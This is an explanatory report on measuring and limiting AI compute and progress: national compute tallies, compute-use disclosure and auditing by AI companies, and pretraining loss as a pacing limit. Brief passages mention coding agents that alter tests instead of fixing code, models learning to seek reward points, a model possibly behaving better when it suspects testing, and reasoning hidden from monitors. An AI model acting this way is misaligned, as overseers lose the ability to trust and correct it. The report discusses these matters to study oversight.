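In June 2026, the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen submitted LineShine to the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which called it "a previously unlisted system". Until then, the fastest Chinese machine on the list was the ten-year-old Sunway TaihuLight, in 24th place. LineShine is almost 24 times as fast. It accounted for 59% of the growth in the list's total performance in the six months to June, and in November it still made up 11% of the total.

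The November 2025 TOP500 list showed no Chinese machine near the top ten, although China had at least two. The November 2026 highlights state that "no other big system from China was reported" (TOP500, 2026), but China may have others that were not submitted.

LineShine, with a 16-bit peak of 10.9 exaflop/s, would have raised China's total AI computing power in the March 2025 database by only about 6%. Whether to count it at all depends on the definition of an AI chip, because LineShine has no accelerators and Pilz and colleagues weren't sure whether processors of this kind qualified. They faced the same problem with Sunway OceanLight, one of the exascale machines from 2021, and decided to include it.

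### How H100-equivalents move

Chips can be compared by memory bandwidth as well as peak arithmetic, and bandwidth often matters more for running finished models, as with the H20. The table uses the specifications given earlier to convert LineShine's Chinese LX2 processor and two American chips into H100s by both measures. The LX2 equals 240 ÷ 989 = 0.24 H100s by peak arithmetic and 4.0 ÷ 3.35 = 1.19 by memory bandwidth.

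| Chip | 16-bit dense peak, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | H100-equivalents by peak | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LX2 (Chinese) | 240 | 4.0 | 0.24 | 1.19 |
| H200 (American) | 989 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| H20 (American, made for China) | 148 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |

One H200 equals 4.1 LX2s by peak speed but 1.2 by memory bandwidth. LineShine as a whole equals about 11,000 H100s by peak speed and 54,000 by bandwidth. The bandwidth figure makes LineShine look more capable than it is, because each LX2 has only about 33 gigabytes of this fast memory, less than half as much as an H100, and reads its other memory more slowly.

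The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. If one country had a million H100s and another a million H20s, the first would have 6.7 times as much computing power by peak arithmetic speed but 16% less by memory bandwidth. The million or so H20s missing from the database would add about 150,000 H100-equivalents to China's total by peak speed, or 1.2 million by bandwidth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* recommends using arithmetic speed to judge a country's capacity for training and memory bandwidth to judge its capacity for running models.

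Simple chip counts are worse than either. One public estimate is that Tencent acquired 230,000 "Hoppers", a name that covers the H100, the H800 and the H20, in 2024. By peak speed, that could mean anywhere from 34,000 H100-equivalents, if all the chips were H20s, to 230,000, if none were.

### The minimum a tally should state

Two national totals are comparable only if both come with the following details:

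- the date, and whether the total includes planned, delivered or only running systems
- whether speeds are measured or peak, at what precision, and dense or sparse
- total memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed
- whether chips count towards the country where they stand, the owner's country or the user's
- the estimated share of each country's capacity that the count includes, and the basis for that estimate
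- what any utilisation rate is a percentage of.

One sentence can hold most of these details. For example, running systems in the database had a dense 16-bit peak of 910 exaflop/s in the US and 190 in China in March 2025, and the count probably covers 10% to 20% of each country's capacity. China's ministry could make its total far more useful by adding a label such as "16-bit, dense".

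## Reporting how AI companies use their compute

Rules based on a single training run miss most of what a leading AI company does with its chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size of California's threshold, costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about 1.4% of that spending. The rest can pay for experiments, generated data, internal AI agents and customers' requests. Some proposals from 2026 would therefore make companies report all their compute, broken down by purpose.

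The proposals come from a debate about "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models until safety work catches up. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

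Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how much research compute matters:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work done by AI. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is less than half, because a company with more productive researchers would also buy them more compute for experiments. On this argument, the case for limiting research compute is stronger.

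### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic included compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

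From 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within the research that AI systems carried out, the safety share was about 12%.

Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. It didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, and it left out the compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. It also warns that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor measure of overall effort. It calls the measurements prototypes and says that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks.

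A single week is also a short sample. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in a week, including 50 for one large training run and 6 for safety. If the run ends and the company uses those chips to serve customers instead, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 12%, although safety research hasn't changed. The Green500 had a similar problem when owners could choose which part of a run to measure.

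### Dean and Larsen's compute report

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed enforcing a temporary pause by controlling how companies use their compute, for example by requiring a minimum share for outside customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) later described in more detail how a company would produce figures on its compute use and how an auditor would check them.

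The company logs every job in chip-hours rather than FLOP, so nobody has to estimate utilisation. It also records the type of chip, the time, and the user or account responsible. For research jobs, it keeps the code and datasets, and records which AI agent started the job and which other jobs it started in turn. For customers' requests, it records the model, the amount of text, and whether any of that text feeds into training. It keeps transcripts unless the customer's contract forbids it.

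The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the conversion ratios. The ratios affect each activity's reported share because companies may use their newest chips for different work from their older ones. If a company uses 100,000 Nvidia B200s for research and 230,000 H100s to serve customers, research accounts for 30% of its chip-hours but 50% of its compute, measured by peak 16-bit speed.

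**Classifying.** People and AI systems sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.

The estimate of idle capacity covers spare machines, downtime and new racks that aren't yet in use. Without it, the categories wouldn't add up to the company's total compute.

The result might look like this made-up example from Dean and Larsen:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
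| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The second row is there because a model's answers to customers can become training data for the next model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes running models longer to serve customers from running them longer during training, where the effects are harder to predict and could include a form of self-improvement. Reporting all running of models as one category would hide this difference.

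The company might publish its allocation every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute reported outside that category was really used for capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one misclassified project. If the share was only 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but 97% over six reports with fresh samples. This check works only if readers can recognise a misclassified project from its description.

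**Auditing.** A third party verifies the report. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial filings or a dedicated regulation, where false statements would carry heavier penalties.

In their example of a slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. By Tadepalli's formula, this cut would slow software progress by about 42% if labour stayed the same. The slowdown would probably be larger, since AI labour also needs compute. But a limit on the share alone wouldn't last, because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 20% of the total would be more compute than the original 66% after about ten months. A lasting limit would have to cap the number of H100-equivalent hours or keep lowering the permitted share.

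### A project with two purposes

Suppose a company trains a program that detects when its coding agents cheat, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the software. The safety team wants to use it to catch dishonest behaviour. The team that trains the agents could also use it to reject bad solutions, which would make the next agents better programmers.

If the company uses 1,000 units of research compute, with 60 on work that is clearly about safety and 40 on the detector, its safety share is 10% with the detector counted as safety work and 6% without it. Classifying by the team's purpose gives 10%. Dean and Larsen would count the detector as capabilities work, giving 6%, because their capabilities category includes anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's method also gives 6%, because it leaves dual-purpose work out of the safety total.

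In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that doubtful work should count as capabilities work. They consider the boundary too fuzzy for any definition to predict correctly which projects will speed up AI progress. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still slows progress when companies rename or rearrange their work. They think wrongly counting a harmless project is a much smaller problem than missing one that speeds up progress. They also wouldn't spend much time on projects that use very little compute.

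The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it leaves companies free to use their remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. The drawback is that, under a limit, the cheating detector would compete with ordinary capabilities research for compute, and a company might cancel the detector. That seems acceptable for a rule meant to slow development, but it makes the same figures a poor measure of how much a company cares about safety.

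### How far an audit could be trusted

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that had promised to cut its capabilities research would have strong reasons to make the remaining research look smaller, and so would its rivals.

Executives might lie, or employees might hide work from them, but Dean and Larsen worry more about two distortions that can happen without explicit deception. A company might use compute outside its own accounts, or classify capabilities work as something else. They recommend that companies state explicitly in each report that they do neither. Executives who may be liable for a false report would then have a reason to check their own company carefully.

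They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to misreport. This estimate depends on auditors having much more than the basic log, and it comes from reasoning about a proposed system rather than from a trial. If the 6% is a share of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities could be using 26%, almost a third more. An audit that accurate could easily confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but it couldn't distinguish a cut to 62% from no cut.

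Outside estimates can help check the total compute a company reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch estimates the compute that five leading developers use, including rented chips. Spending can provide a second check. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million H100s for a quarter, so a company that spent that much but logged far fewer hours would need to explain the difference. Neither check shows what the chips were doing, so both are better at finding missing compute than misclassified compute.

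### Pretraining loss as a limit

A limit on compute, even on all research compute, doesn't account for better algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring what training achieves instead. He wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss and use that measure in shared safety standards.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. To measure the loss, researchers give the model text that it hasn't seen and check what probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

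loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. If the probability were one half, the loss would be 0.69. A lower loss is better. Perplexity expresses the same measurement as e raised to the power of the loss.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Loss measures broad ability with one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could use it as an early warning of new abilities.

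OpenAI's figures show how soon such a limit might matter. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Its best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732. OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, compared with 17 months at the old rate.

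Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who is unsure that loss is exactly the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. The main advantage of a loss limit over California's compute threshold is that it accounts for this efficiency. An efficient model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would reach the same loss limit as a wasteful one trained with 10²⁶.

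### Kaplan's reply

Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He praised loss as a research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. His first objection was that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
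|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

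Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the Claude and GPT-4o loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss in its own units and on its own data. OpenAI, for example, used text from its own codebase. It therefore isn't meaningful to say that the Claude models have a third of GPT-4o's loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. They also note that Pachocki himself had already listed four difficulties: comparing companies, linking loss to evaluations that developers can act on, missing progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go.

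A shared test set wouldn't resolve Kaplan's second objection, that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Loss depends on the training method and on how closely the format of the test text matches that of the training text. Changing either can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, by contrast, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. They expect auditors to notice anything so blatant, and worry more about honest changes in training that nobody can clearly classify as gaming.

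Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to seek points instead of doing the task as intended. He also compared four Claude models that went through the same round of training after pretraining. In automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

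Kaplan acknowledges that the audit evidence is thin. It covers only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. There is also an opposing risk, since OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve as well. His first objection is much stronger than his third because it rests on measured results from both companies.

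Larsen and colleagues would support a loss limit, although they prefer other proposals. They mainly worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Limits on research compute have a similar problem, because a company can quickly move its chips back to capabilities work.

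### Using several measures together

Pachocki's proposal already mentions "other measurements", so the disagreement is mostly about which ones should accompany loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after all training is finished, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Combining the measures helps because a change that hides progress from one often leaves it visible in another. If a developer responds to a loss limit by doing more reinforcement learning, its capability scores rise and its compute report shows where the chip-hours went. If it moves capabilities research into another category, its declared research compute falls while its models keep improving at the old rate. Better algorithms could produce the same pattern, so an auditor would have to treat the mismatch as a reason to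 check the records. The relationship between the measures also changes over time. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's capability scores hadn't accelerated nearly as much as its loss.

Neither loss nor compute directly shows how much AI contributes to AI research and development. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how the tasks were done, and a separate Claude model graded the results. Because Anthropic relied on its own models for this, an outside evaluator should repeat at least a sample of the grading. Lorica argues that the measure of AI's contribution and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

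Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. These evaluators could test unreleased models, which matter most for pacing because companies can use them in research long before customers see them. Kaplan also wants developers to wait a number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, so that evaluators have time to examine it.

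Compute logs can help check some commitments that loss figures can't. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. There is no new model whose loss could be measured during the delay, but a compute log would show what Anthropic's chips were doing.
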